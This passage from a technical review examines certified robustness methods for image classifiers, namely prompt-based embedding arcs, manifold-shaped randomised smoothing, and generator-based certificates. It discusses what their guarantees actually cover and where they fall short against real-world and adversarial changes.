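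The proof guarantees that the answer is the same for every embedding on an interval of the arc. The first photograph is the only image used in the calculation, so the proof does not establish that a photograph of a more triangular gyoza has an embedding on the arc. Yang and colleagues assume that similarity to a prompt measures how strongly an image has the property. They also allow for the true embedding to lie up to δ from the arc, in which case the answer is safe wherever the margin over each rival j exceeds δ‖t_c − t_j‖₂. This is the dual-norm formula for a linear classifier, applied to embeddings. With δ = 0.2 and a distance of 1 between the two class prompts, the safe range in the example shrinks from 48.4° to 25.3°.

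The user has to supply δ, and Yang and colleagues do not estimate it for real images. They compare the arc with sequences of pictures that show the intended change. They fit a reference arc to the embeddings of each sequence, calculate the share of each arc on which the original answer holds, and measure the difference between the two shares. For generated pictures of pets with changing texture, the average difference was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 18.1 for ExactLine on a straight line between two images. For real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, it was 26.8 points, compared with 31.9. For aircraft backgrounds, the prompts did slightly worse than the straight line, with a difference of 14.9 points compared with 13.0.

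A gap of 26.8 points is large for something meant to stand in for a change of viewpoint. The reference is not fully independent either, since the researchers used the model's own similarity scores to help order the real photographs. They recommend the certificates as a supplement to testing and warn against reading them as guarantees for arbitrary real-world changes or safety-critical use. The method looks more convincing as a quick way to diagnose which descriptions push a model towards which mistakes.

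### Noise shaped by similar images

Randomised manifold smoothing doesn't need a generator or a prompt. For an input x, Niazi and colleagues find the 500 most similar training images and calculate the main directions in which those images vary, along with the variance λ_j in each direction. They then add Gaussian noise to x with standard deviation τ√λ_j in direction j and no noise in any other direction. The smoothed classifier takes the usual majority vote.

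Rescaling each direction by 1/√λ_j makes the noise equal in all the chosen directions, so the standard proof gives a certified radius r = τΦ⁻¹(p_A). Undoing the scaling turns the ball of this radius into an ellipsoid that extends r√λ_j from x in direction j. The ellipsoid therefore extends farther in directions where similar images vary more. It has at most 500 dimensions, in a space of about 150,000 pixel values.

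The certificate guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the vote is the same at every point of this ellipsoid, provided the noise keeps the shape calculated at x. If an attacker submits another point of the ellipsoid and the system looks up the nearest images again, it will use different noise, and the certificate does not cover its answer. Niazi and colleagues cite a proof that input-dependent noise can make certificates unsound unless it varies slowly enough.

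On 100 photographs of faces, they tested a classifier that detects smiles. At τ = 1, 86% of images were correctly classified and certified. Ordinary smoothing, which adds equal noise to every pixel value, reached 45%, but the comparison is unfair because its total noise was more than six times as large and made the classifier output "no smile" almost every time. With the total noise matched, ordinary smoothing still reached only 47%. Equal noise in the 500 chosen directions reached 82%, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the directions and little from the scaling.

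These percentages include certificates of any size, and the certified ellipsoids are small. After the rescaling, one unit is one standard deviation of the similar images. With the 100 samples per image used here, r cannot exceed 1.5τ, but a typical noise sample has length √500·τ, or about 22τ. The similar images are about 22 units or more from x on average, so at τ = 1 the certificate extends at most about 7% of the way from x to a typical similar image. The paper illustrates the method with noisy faces whose smiles, hair and skin tone have visibly changed, but samples that far from x are outside the certified set.

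### Changes outside the learned set

The main objection to all these methods is that a certificate covers only what the generator, the prompts or the neighbouring images can express. Checking whether a given image is covered is also harder with a learned set than with a norm ball, because one has to search for a latent vector that reproduces the image, and a failed search does not prove that none exists.

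Yuan and colleagues accept that GCERT cannot certify a face recogniser against somebody opening their eyes if the generator was trained only on faces with closed eyes. They argue that every verifier is limited to the property it checks, and that users can retrain the generator on any change that worries them. The first point is fair, but users can work out from its definition which inputs an ℓ∞ ball contains, whereas labelling a latent direction "fog" does not specify which kinds of fog it covers.

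A better reply is that coverage can be measured. Wong and Kolter's necessary-subset test works on images outside the generator's training data, so one can report how closely the set matches new examples. Adding a small pixel ball to the learned set could turn this measurement into a proof. The longer network then has two inputs, the latent vector and the pixel noise, and the conjugate is the sum of two dual norms. A certificate for this enlarged set covers every real change within the ball's radius of a generated image. The gap between real and generated images is currently too wide for this, since on the same assumption about pixel scale, an error of 0.005 on a CIFAR-10 image is an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9, nearly eight times the usual radius of 0.5.

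The published tests on unseen kinds of change are weaker evidence than they look. Wong and Kolter's three unseen corruptions were Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, and each belongs to a family with other members in the training data. For these three, they report the classifier's accuracy but not the distance to the learned set. The smoothed network with the largest noise, which had the most certificates at radius 3.9, scored 65.0% on them, slightly below the standard network's 68.1%. Niazi and colleagues removed one facial attribute at a time from the training data, such as eyeglasses, and still obtained certificates for faces that had it. But the certified changes around a face with glasses are those found among faces without glasses, so they do not include putting glasses on.

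Even perfect results on held-out examples would answer only part of the objection. If 3,000 new photographs of fog all lay inside the learned set, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand photographs from the same source lie outside it. That is useful for a car that has to cope with ordinary fog, but an adversary can search for the exceptions or use a different source. Sharif and colleagues used an optimiser to produce their coloured spectacle frames, so a generator trained on people wearing ordinary glasses would be unlikely to produce them. Certificates were supposed to end the arms race between attacks and defences, but retraining the generator on those frames would help only until somebody optimised a new pattern.

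The lighting generator's set provides no coverage against an adversary who controls the pixels. The generator has 256 latent numbers and its images have about 70,000 pixel values, so almost any pixel noise, however small, moves an image out of the set.

The reply works best when something outside the model limits the adversary. An adversary who can only move a lamp around a room controls just a few parameters, even though nobody can write down a formula for the resulting images. One could photograph the room with the lamp at closely spaced positions, check that the learned set reproduces each photograph, and add a pixel ball large enough to cover the positions in between. Choosing the size of that ball would still require a limit on how fast the image can change as the lamp moves, just as rotation certificates need such a limit between sampled angles.
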